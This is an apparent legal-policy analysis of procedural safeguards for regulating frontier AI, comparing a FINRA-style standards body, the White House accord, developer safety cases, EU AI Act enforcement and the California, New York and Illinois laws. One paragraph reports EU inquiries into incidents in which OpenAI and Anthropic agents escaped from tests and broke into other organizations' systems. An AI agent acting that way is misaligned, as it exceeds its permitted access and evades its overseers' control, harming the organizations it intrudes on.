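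FINRA published a draft in May 2019 and took comments until July, though section 19(b) does not require this. It filed the proposed rule with the SEC in November 2020, and the SEC published it for comment in December. The SEC extended its deadline and then opened proceedings on whether to reject the rule, while FINRA answered the comments and amended its proposal. The SEC approved the rule on July 30, 2021, close to the 240-day limit, and the rule took effect on January 1, 2022.

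The rule also sets procedures for each firm that crosses its threshold. FINRA staff first check whether the firm's numbers are misleading. A firm that crosses the threshold for the first time can reduce its staff to get back below it. Otherwise, the firm can argue its case to FINRA before a decision and ask for an expedited hearing afterwards. Before blocking a model, an AI standards body could similarly let the developer explain a high benchmark score or add a safeguard.

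The whole process took 32 months, though 16 of those passed between the end of FINRA's own comment period and the filing. A standards body that updated its tests every quarter could not work at this speed. Even the SEC's basic 45-day review would take half a quarter, and two more updates would be due by the end of a 240-day review. Congress could let the body replace outdated test questions immediately, subject to later suspension, and require full approval only when it changed which models the rules covered or the score they needed.

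### Constitutional limits on private regulators

Congress cannot hand this power to developers outright. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers, together with the miners, set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. Four years later it upheld a coal law under which industry boards proposed prices but a federal commission made the final decision. Courts have since treated government control over the final decision as central in such cases.

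The railroad cases show why it matters when a regulator competes with the companies it regulates. In 2008 Congress told Amtrak, the national passenger railroad, to write performance standards for its trains jointly with a federal agency. The standards put pressure on freight railroads, which own most of the track Amtrak uses. An arbitrator could settle the standards if Amtrak and the agency disagreed.

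The D.C. Circuit struck this arrangement down in 2013 because it considered Amtrak a private company. In *Department of Transportation v. Association of American Railroads* (2015), the Supreme Court held that Amtrak counted as part of the government for this purpose. The D.C. Circuit ruled against the law again in 2016, because due process does not allow a self-interested company to regulate its competitors, even if it is part of the government. In 2018 the court removed only the arbitrator from the law and let the rest stand. Without the arbitrator, the agency could refuse any standard it disliked.

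Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would have the same conflict of interest if a law made their industry body's tests compulsory for Meta or for developers of open models. Appointing independent directors would reduce the conflict, but under *Association of American Railroads* it would be much safer to give a government agency a veto as well.

*FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) suggests that the government doesn't have to supervise a private body closely. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses a private company to estimate how much telephone and internet companies must pay into a fund that subsidizes service in poor and rural areas. The resulting charge takes effect if the FCC does nothing for 14 days. The Supreme Court upheld the arrangement 6–3 because the company follows the FCC's rules and only makes recommendations, which the FCC can reject. The ruling lends some support to a similar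 arrangement in which an AI body's test updates take effect unless an agency objects. However, the company mostly did arithmetic under detailed FCC rules, while an AI standards body would decide how dangerous a model is allowed to be.

The overseer may also have to review a severe penalty before it takes effect. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), FINRA accused a brokerage of breaking an earlier order and tried to expel it through a fast procedure. Expulsion would have closed the business before the SEC could review the case. The D.C. Circuit found this probably unconstitutional. It let FINRA's hearing go ahead but barred FINRA from expelling the firm until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the time to ask for review had run out.

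A developer could cite *Alpine* if the body shut it out of the US market. The argument would be weaker against a 30-day delay to one model, because a developer like Google could keep selling its other models while it appealed. A startup with no other product to sell would have a better case.

In 2020 Congress created a private authority, modeled on FINRA, to regulate horse racing under the FTC. An appeals court found the law unconstitutional in 2022 because the FTC could reject the authority's rules but not rewrite them, whereas the SEC can rewrite FINRA's. Within weeks, Congress gave the FTC the power to rewrite the authority's rules. Any bill for an AI standards body should give the overseeing agency that power from the start.

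### Duties at each stage of the Hassabis plan

The same tests would come with very different duties depending on who made them compulsory:

| Version of the plan | Public comments? | Reasons for the developer? | Appeal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private body with voluntary review | Only if it chooses | Only if its rules or a contract promise them | Only if its rules provide one |
| A federal agency adopts the tests as a rule | Yes, before the agency adopts them | Yes, if the agency blocks a model | To a court, under the APA |
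| Congress copies the FINRA model | Yes, through the overseeing agency | Yes, by statute | To the overseeing agency, then a court |

Either compulsory version would need authority from Congress. The agency would also have to avoid export controls, which are exempt from most of these duties.

In the voluntary stage, a developer could in theory refuse to follow a result it disliked, but cloud companies, insurers and government buyers might start to demand a passing grade. A developer that lost business this way could not sue under the APA, but it might have an antitrust claim.

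In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange told its member firms to cut their private telephone lines to a Texas securities dealer and refused to tell him why or give him a hearing. The exchange argued that its duty to police its members protected it from antitrust law, but the Supreme Court disagreed because the exchange had denied him a fair procedure. In 1985, the Court held that a private group does not break antitrust law merely by skipping a hearing, so an excluded developer would usually also have to show that the body had real market power. Three of the leading frontier developers acting together might well have it.

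Antitrust law also gives some protection against packed votes. In 1980 a private association was about to approve plastic pipe for electrical wiring in a code that many states adopt as law. Makers of steel pipe recruited new members to attend the association's meeting and vote, and the proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court held in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) that the steel companies were not immune from an antitrust suit, even though they aimed to influence what governments adopted. Developers of closed models would take a similar risk if they wrote tests to keep open models off the market.

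Antitrust law also gives developers a reason to want government oversight. Without that oversight, an agreement among competitors to slow development, such as Hassabis's idea of a coordinated slowdown, could be illegal even if the reason for it is good. Courts have shielded some decisions by stock exchanges and FINRA's predecessor from antitrust claims because the SEC supervised them.

### Funding, secrecy and public trust

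The most detailed critique is *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, published by the Council on Foreign Relations. Vinh Nguyen was the chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, and Elham Tabassi was NIST's chief AI advisor. The three authors think a body like FINRA could work but doubt that developers should pay for the standards that govern them. They compare this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies that issued securities paid the agencies that rated them.

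FINRA requires public governors to outnumber industry representatives on its board, but Nguyen and colleagues note that conflicts of interest among the public governors can still bias a board towards the industry. They therefore propose that people paid only with non-industry money define what "safe" and "tested" mean, while developers pay for shared testing equipment and independent institutions such as the research organization RAND evaluate the models. Developers would commit money and model access together for several years, so that they could not quietly withdraw either.

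This separation would reduce the developers' influence, but someone else would have to pay for the standards. A compulsory fee might be easier to sustain than donations. Since 2002, public companies have had to pay fees to support the private board that writes US accounting standards, and a company that dislikes a standard can't withhold its share. A compulsory fee would keep companies from threatening to stop paying, though it would not satisfy critics who want no industry money at all.

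An AI standards body would face a secrecy problem that FINRA never had. It would see every major developer's unreleased models, which would make it a prime target for spies, and it would discover capabilities that the government wanted to classify. Nguyen and colleagues fear that it could turn into a branch of the intelligence services without their usual protections, or else avoid dangerous subjects. They recommend a small group with security clearances to advise on the tests but not write them, and three levels of disclosure: public ratings, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details.

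Those levels would let a developer see the findings and reply to them, which is much of what the D.C. Circuit required in *Hesai*. But the public would learn very little from a rating alone, so the body should also publish a short explanation of each result.

The council's experts argue that people won't accept a body that measures only what companies and security agencies fear and ignores jobs, privacy and inequality. They would reserve seats for public interest groups and allied governments, and protect funding for research on people's rights. They do not propose public comment on the tests or a way for developers to appeal, so the affected public would have representatives but no right to a response.

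A compulsory body would also need a statute broad enough to cover these subjects. In 2024 a federal appeals court struck down the SEC's approval of Nasdaq rules on disclosing board diversity because the rules had too little to do with the purposes of the Exchange Act. If Congress passed an AI law that covered only catastrophic risk, a developer could challenge a required privacy test on the same ground.

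Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, still prefers independent standards and audits to a regulator controlled by the White House. White House control is a reasonable worry after the events of the summer. But the SEC and the courts do much to keep FINRA fair, so removing the government would also remove the officials and judges who could make an AI standards body explain its decisions.

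### The White House accord

On September 29, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page accord with President Trump. They promised four layers of control over the training and deployment of frontier models, as described in Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. On December 3 the companies met the Super Intelligence Force, which oversees the accord, and agreed on dates that Reuters reported:

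| Promise | Who answers to whom | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Controls on dangerous capabilities and on models that access systems in unintended ways | Staff report to a board committee | Announce a process by December 31, 2026; minimum standards by January 31, 2027 |
| A team that checks the controls | The team reports to the board committee | Form the team by December 31, 2026 |
| An outside auditor or evaluator | The auditor reports to the board committee | Hire one by December 31, 2026 |
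| An independent board committee | No reporting duty to the government or the public | Aim to meet by January 31, 2027 |

All the reports therefore stay inside the company. The four promises do not include publishing an audit, consulting anyone outside, or holding back a model that fails. The accord also leaves the companies to meet and write their own standards. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the accord as saying that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

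Londono (2026) points out in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* that each company picks its own auditor. Public companies also choose and pay the accountants who audit their finances, but after the Enron scandal Congress created a board that inspects those accountants and can punish them. Nobody yet inspects or punishes AI auditors in this way. The planned Standards Authority would certify them, but the same developers would set it up.

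Trump called the accord "morally binding", and it may also have a little legal force. Londono notes that the FTC could enforce the companies' public promises, because breaking one can be a deceptive business practice. In 2012 the FTC used this power to put Facebook under an order over its privacy promises, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating it. The penalty depended on the order, since the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive promise. The FTC would also struggle to show that a company had broken a promise to "aim" to hold a meeting. Its chairman also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, so politics may affect whom it investigates.

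Shareholders may also be able to sue. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's highest court let a shareholder sue the directors of an ice cream company after its contaminated products killed three people. The board had no committee or regular process for overseeing food safety. The accord's board committees could help directors defend against such a claim, but the committees' records could also show that directors had ignored a warning. The directors would owe their duty to the company and its shareholders, rather than to people harmed by a model.

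The Dumfries House Principles are a still looser commitment. King Charles III convened Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies to write them, and the companies sent executives to Buckingham Palace for the launch on December 4. The principles call for developers and deployers to share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms", but their drafters did not design them to shape future regulation, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

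### Developers' own release reviews

A developer can also impose procedures on itself. OpenAI announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by its own staff, and another before release.

A safety case resembles the reasoned decision that courts demand of agencies. Its writer has to state a conclusion, connect it to test results and deal with the evidence against it. In Britain, offshore oil operators have had to submit safety cases since the 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people, and a regulator can refuse to accept them. OpenAI, by contrast, reviews its own safety cases. If it approved a weak one, no court could set the release aside under *State Farm*,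 and if it skipped the review, nobody could invoke the *Accardi* rule, because both doctrines apply only to government agencies.

Without a skeptical reader, a safety case can become a formality. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the manufacturer and the officials who worked on the safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. AI developers have a further reason to make this mistake, since they could lose months of sales to a rival if release is refused.

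OpenAI could reduce this risk without waiting for a law. It could publish a version of each safety case without the dangerous details, let an outside evaluator write a dissent, and publicly promise to wait a fixed number of days between publication and release. That promise would give the FTC a specific commitment to enforce. A regulator already has a legal claim to the company's reasoning, since developers that sign the EU's code of practice must explain their safety decisions to it.

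## What procedures do the frontier AI laws in Europe and the US states contain?

European Union law requires the Commission, the EU's executive, to hear a developer and give reasons before it restricts a model, though in an emergency the hearing can come afterwards. California, New York and Illinois require developers to explain publicly how they manage risk, but do not let any official hold back a model. Of the three state laws, only California's is in force. New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027, and Illinois's phases in from the same date.

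### Reasons and hearings in EU law

The EU's duty to give reasons comes from Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, in *Part Six Institutional and Financial Provisions*, which requires legal acts to "state the reasons on which they are based". The duty covers both general rules and decisions about one company. Under a 2009 ruling summarized in New Law Journal's *European Union* (2010), the reasons must be clear enough for the people affected to understand them and for a court to review them.

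EU courts expect a less detailed explanation for a general rule than US courts do. In a case about banana imports, reproduced by Lexploria, the Court of Justice held that an institution does not have to justify each technical choice if it makes its main objective clear. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The Commission could probably change that threshold with a fairly short explanation, whereas a US agency would have to answer every significant comment about it.

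A single company has stronger rights under Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights (European Union, 2012), which gives every person a right to be heard before EU officials take an individual measure against them. It also gives them access to their file, subject to confidentiality, and requires officials to give reasons for their decisions.

The Court of Justice applied similar principles to a technical decision in *Technische Universität München* (1991). The university wanted to import a Japanese electron microscope without paying duty, and the Commission refused because its experts thought a European model was just as good. The Court ruled against the Commission because the experts lacked the relevant scientific knowledge and the Commission had not let the university present its case or given adequate reasons. It said these safeguards matter even more when officials have wide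 discretion. A developer could use the same argument against a restriction based on a poorly designed benchmark.

The right to be heard is less clear when a general rule affects mainly one company. In 2020 the Commission raised duties on certain lighters in retaliation for US tariffs, and Zippo, which made most of them, complained that the Commission had not heard it first. The EU's General Court agreed with Zippo in 2023. The Commission appealed, arguing that the right does not cover general measures. An advocate general, who advises the Court of Justice, agreed that the right did not apply, according to the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *CJEU Case C‑811/23 P / Opinion*. If the Court takes that view, a developer might have no right to a hearing on a threshold that only its model exceeds.

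The public has no general legal right to take part in EU rulemaking either (Mendes 2014). Since 2015 the Commission has usually published draft implementing rules for four weeks of comments, but it does so as a matter of policy. Commenters it ignores therefore have much weaker grounds for a court challenge than they would in the United States.

### Drafting the code of practice

The AI Act leaves much of the detail for general-purpose models to a code of practice. Developers can show that they comply with the Act by signing the code or in some other way. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, may invite all developers to help draw up the code, according to Article 56 as reproduced by the website EU Artificial Intelligence Act. Civil society groups, academics and others "may support the process". The European Commission's *Recital 116* adds only that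 the AI Office could consult civil society "where appropriate". The Act therefore gives developers a more prominent role than other groups, though nobody has a right to participate.

The AI Office chose to involve many more people. The European Commission (2024) invited developers, companies that build on their models, civil society, copyright holders and academics to apply by August 25, 2024, and nearly 1,000 joined. Akin's *EU Extends Deadline to Participate in Development of General-Purpose AI Code* (2024) explains that participants were divided among four working groups, with chairs and vice-chairs appointed by the AI Office. The 13 chairs and vice-chairs, independent experts who included Yoshua Bengio, wrote the code.

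| Version | Date | Time for written feedback | Notable feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | November 14, 2024 | 2 weeks | Listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks |
| Second draft | December 19, 2024 | 27 days, over the holidays | Added detailed measures and performance indicators |
| Third draft | March 11, 2025 | 19 days | Made it optional to assess discrimination and some other risks |
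| Final code | July 10, 2025 | None | Told developers to consider fundamental rights when they look for further risks |

Requirements could change substantially between drafts, as they did for discrimination. The first draft would have required every signatory to assess it, along with cyberattacks and loss of control. After the third draft made this assessment optional, civil society groups protested, and several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act told the Commission that the change was undemocratic. The final code still does not include discrimination among the four risks that developers must always assess, but it requires them to consider risks to fundamental rights when they decide what else to assess. This gave the critics part of what they wanted, although nobody outside the drafting group can be sure that their protests were the reason.

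Two groups that monitor lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained in April 2025 that access was unequal. Developers had their own workshops with the chairs, while most other participants had to submit questions online and vote for the ones they wanted answered. Developers know which measures are feasible and have to carry them out, which justifies asking them technical questions but does not explain why their critics could not attend the workshops and respond.

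Industry was unhappy too, though more about the code's content than access. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Organizations representing authors, musicians and publishers said the drafters had ignored their detailed feedback on copyright. Several of the largest developers signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

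The EU drafting was far more open than the White House's work on its framework in August 2026, since anyone could read each EU draft and compare it with the previous one. But the chairs did not have to answer objections, and they published no draft between March and July 2025, so participants could not comment on the final changes. A US agency that made a large change at that stage might have had to publish a new notice.

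The code is voluntary, but developers have good reasons to sign it. The Commission has said it will trust signatories more and send other companies more requests for information (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). The Commission can also give a code general validity across the EU. According to the European Commission, the AI Office and a board of national representatives must first assess whether the code is adequate and publish their assessments. These assessments are the closest the process comes to a statement of reasons.

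The code also requires developers to give reasons. A signatory whose model poses systemic risk must send the AI Office a report explaining how it tested the model and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The report is normally due by the time the developer releases the model in the EU. The developer has to publish only a summary, and only if that would help to assess or reduce the risk.

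### What the AI Office must do before it restricts a model

A developer does not need approval from the European Commission's AI Office to release a model. Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model "where necessary and appropriate". The office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer first, but it doesn't have to. If the developer offers to reduce the risk during that dialogue, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter.

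Under Article 93, the Commission can request safeguards against a systemic risk only if an evaluation of the model has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". Oddly, the article sets no such condition for the most severe measure, withdrawing the model altogether. A court would probably still want good evidence, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate.

Article 94 of the AI Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, gives model developers the procedural rights that sellers of other products have under Article 18 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019). Officials must state the "exact grounds" of a measure and tell the company how to challenge it. They must give the company at least ten working days to respond before they act. If the matter is too urgent for that, they must hear the company as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review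 the measure.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's June letter to Anthropic would have had trouble meeting this standard. He could have skipped the ten days by claiming urgency, but he would still have had to state his grounds more precisely, tell Anthropic where to appeal, and reconsider the decision after hearing the company.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out a longer procedure for fines. The Commission sends the developer its preliminary findings and allows at least 21 days for a written reply. The developer also receives the documents mentioned in the findings, with confidential parts blacked out. The developer's outside lawyers and technical experts can usually read the full documents if they promise not to share them, even with the developer. This arrangement resembles the use of cleared reviewers suggested earlier for a US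 hybrid procedure, except that the developer chooses the experts.

### A consultation on the emergency power

The same regulation contains the EU's fastest way to stop a release. Under Article 5(3), the Commission can order interim measures if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects. These can keep a model off the market on a "prima facie" finding, meaning the evidence at first sight points to a breach of the Act. The article sets no time limit for the order.

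The Commission consulted the public on a draft. CCIA Europe's *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026), a response from a technology industry association, shows what one well-informed commenter wanted. The final regulation met some of its requests, at least in part:

| What CCIA Europe wanted | What the final regulation provides |
|---|---|
| At least four weeks to answer preliminary findings, instead of 14 days | At least 21 days, and a developer can ask for more |
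| Waivers of the 50-page limit on replies | No waivers, but annexes of evidence do not count |
| A way to object to an outside expert | Developers can submit reasoned observations |
| No power to make a developer switch off its access logs during a test | The power remains, where confidentiality requires it |
| No interim measures against models | The power remains |

The regulation allows 4,700 characters a page, so the 50-page limit leaves room for close to 40,000 words. The deadline matters more, because a developer may need to repeat the Commission's tests before it can dispute them.

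The association's most serious objection was that the AI Act allows interim measures only against AI systems, the finished products built on models, and not against the models themselves. The Commission can use implementing regulations to work out the details of a law, but not to give itself new powers. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already lets it request a model's withdrawal, so an interim order just does the same thing faster. But a request after a full inquiry differs from an order based on a first look at the evidence, and a developer who challenged such an order in court would have a reasonable case.

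CCIA Europe also complained that Article 5(3) includes no right to be heard. That objection is weaker, because Article 94 of the Act already gives developers a hearing before or after the measure.

The regulation's preamble states only that the Commission may request measures before it opens formal proceedings, which does not address the objection about the Commission's powers. Under *Ohio v. EPA*, a US agency that ignored such an important comment would risk having a court block its rule. In the EU, the association would have to argue that the power itself is unlawful, since the lack of a reply is probably not sufficient grounds for a challenge.

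### The AI Office's first months of enforcement

The AI Office's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026, a year after developers' duties did. In the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the office said it would try informal "technical compliance dialogues" first and use its formal powers if those were not enough. Like the White House's private requests, these talks produce no decision that a developer can appeal, but they do take place under a published law.

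The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month, on August 29 according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* or August 24 according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Some requests concerned safety, security and outside testing. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published a detailed summary of their training data and had not joined the informal talks. Mondaq notes that each request must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline, so companies receive some reasons even at this early step.

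In October, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI agents escaped from tests and broke into other organizations' systems. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research, but people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg (*Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*) that the companies might have failed to assess risks properly during their internal research.

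Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was studying the replies. Fines could reach 3% of a company's yearly sales, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

It is unclear whether the office can keep up with the procedures these cases require. Christoph describes the office's unit for the most advanced models as small and cites a report recommending at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. An understaffed office may prefer informal settlements, which need fewer written findings.

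### What the state laws require of developers

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Alston & Bird (2026). Its main duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10^26 operations. Each must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a report summarizing its risk assessments and the role of any outside testers.

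SB 53 also makes these developers follow their own frameworks. If a developer violates its framework, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. In effect, California applies the *Accardi* rule to private companies. If OpenAI included its internal release reviews in its framework, the state could enforce them.

Letting developers choose the wording of their own frameworks weakens this approach. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for models with high cyber capabilities. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were meant only for models that could also act on their own over long periods. The group could ask the attorney general to investigate, but it had no right to sue. Developers that expect such disputes have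 an incentive to promise less or use vaguer wording.

New York's RAISE Act came closest to restricting releases. The bill that legislators passed in 2025 would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. According to Davis Polk, Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it to resemble California's law. The amendments removed the prohibition. Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It will require developers to publish much the same documents as California's law does. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed California's SB 1047, which contained a similar prohibition.

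Illinois's SB 315 will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply, which neither of the other states requires (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Developers must publish a redacted version of the audit report (Illinois Senate Democrats, *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*). But the duties to have a framework and an audit don't begin until January 2028, a year after the rest of the law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

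The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends required transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a good argument against writing test scores into a statute, but a weaker one for letting developers decide what to disclose. Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines an OpenAI proposal for a federal law, based on the three state laws, that would have each developer write its own framework, report on its own models and decide what to leave out. Khan suggests giving a regulator the complete version and letting someone else settle disputes over what the public may see.

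SB 53 has a similar gap because nobody has to approve a developer's redactions before the model is released. The developer can redact trade secrets or details that would endanger security. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the complete text for five years.

### Who can make rules under the state laws

New York's law gives an agency the most room to add detail. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, can adopt rules to implement the act, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. Under New York's administrative procedure law, the office must normally accept comments for at least 60 days. It must then publish an assessment of the issues raised and explain why it rejected significant alternatives. People affected by a rule can challenge it in state court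 as arbitrary or beyond the statute.

The department has previously changed a technology rule after public comments. In September 2016 it proposed cybersecurity requirements for financial companies and received more than 150 comments, many calling the proposal too rigid. It then let companies base more of their safeguards on their own risk assessments, postponed the start by two months and took comments again. In *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Davis Wright Tremaine expects the department may seek a similar leading role in AI.

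The office probably could not use its rulemaking power to block the release of models. In 1987 New York's highest court struck down a state council's limits on indoor smoking because the legislature had considered such limits and never adopted them. In 2014 it struck down New York City's limit on the size of sugary drinks for similar reasons. Since legislators removed the ban on risky deployments from the RAISE Act, a court would be suspicious if the office tried to restore it.

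California's agencies have a narrower role. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and can adopt regulations that let developers follow an equivalent federal reporting standard instead of the state's. Before adopting a regulation, a California agency must normally accept public comments for at least 45 days and respond to each objection. Another department will recommend updates to the law's definitions each year, but only the legislature can enact them.

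The Illinois emergency management agency must set up a reporting system for developers and the public. If it does so by rule, it must generally take comments for 45 days and then submit the rule to a committee of legislators, which can block it. None of the three states appeared to have proposed a rule under its law by early December 2026. New York and Illinois have had little reason to hurry because their laws are not yet in force. Congress could still override all three laws.

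So far, the public's main chance to influence the state laws has been in the legislatures, where developers also had a say. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that late amendments addressed concerns from Senate Republicans, a group called Secure AI, the state's emergency agency and Anthropic. The amendments clarified what an audit should cover and how to protect confidential information.

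### Who can contest a decision

Developers have the clearest rights in Europe. They can challenge a restriction before the EU's General Court, and if they are fined, the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. US arbitrary-and-capricious review is more limited.

Others have much weaker rights. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a channel through which companies that build on a model can report its developer. If their complaint leads to proceedings, the Commission must hear them before it closes the case. Members of the public can use a complaint tool for AI systems the office supervises, but this does not make them parties to a decision about a model.

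Interest groups can rarely go to court instead, because EU law normally lets them challenge a decision addressed to someone else only if it concerns them directly and individually. Altius' *EU General Court bars patient association from challenging medicine authorisation refusal* describes how a patients' group failed this test when it tried to challenge a refusal to authorize a drug. ClientEarth's *General court ruling* (2017) reports a similar loss for nongovernmental organizations. A digital rights group that thought the AI Office had wrongly allowed a dangerous model would probably fail too, and so might a hospital that had lost access to a useful one.

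No official in the three states approves or blocks a release, so there is usually no decision to contest. Private citizens cannot sue developers under the acts. In Illinois, only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). California lets employees sue if a developer punishes them for reporting a danger, but this does not give the public a say over the model.

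| Law | Can an official delay a release? | Can an agency make rules? | What must large developers publish? | Who outside government can contest a decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, the Commission | Yes; it usually takes comments but has no general duty to | A summary of training data; a summary of the risk report in some cases | The developer; companies that build on the model can complain |
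| California's SB 53 | No | Only on narrow matters, after 45 days of comments | A risk framework and a report on each new model | Nobody, as to a release |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | No | Yes, after 60 days of comments | Much the same as in California | People affected by a rule can challenge it |
| Illinois's SB 315, from 2027 | No | Mainly a reporting system; 45 days of comments on any rule | A risk framework and a redacted audit, both from 2028 | Nobody, as to a release |

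### One model under both systems

Suppose a developer with $500 million in revenue wants to release Model B, which completed 60 of 100 cyberattack tasks in the earlier example. In Europe, the developer explains to the AI Office why the risk is acceptable. If the office disagrees, it can ask for changes, and the Commission can restrict the model after ten working days, or immediately in an emergency. The developer receives written reasons, which a court can review. Hospitals and security firms that wanted the model may learn very little about why they cannot have it.

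In California, the developer publishes its reasons when it releases the model. Anyone can read them, including rivals and researchers who might spot a mistake. But if the developer's framework permits the release, the attorney general has no clear way to prevent it. If the developer breaks its framework, a $1 million penalty would equal 0.2% of its annual revenue, compared with a maximum of 3% in the EU. The California percentage would be even lower for developers with more revenue.

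The EU procedure is therefore better at making officials justify a restriction, while California's is better at showing the public why a company thought a release was safe. California's approach relies on someone outside the company noticing a bad explanation, and if the model's weights are open, they could easily notice too late.

The EU let many people comment on detailed rules before developers had to follow them, which no US state has yet done. But New York could soon give commenters a legal right to an answer, which participants in the EU's code never had. For example, if New York's new office proposed a rule on what developers may redact, a security researcher could object that the exceptions were too broad, and the office would have to respond publicly to that objection before adopting the rule.
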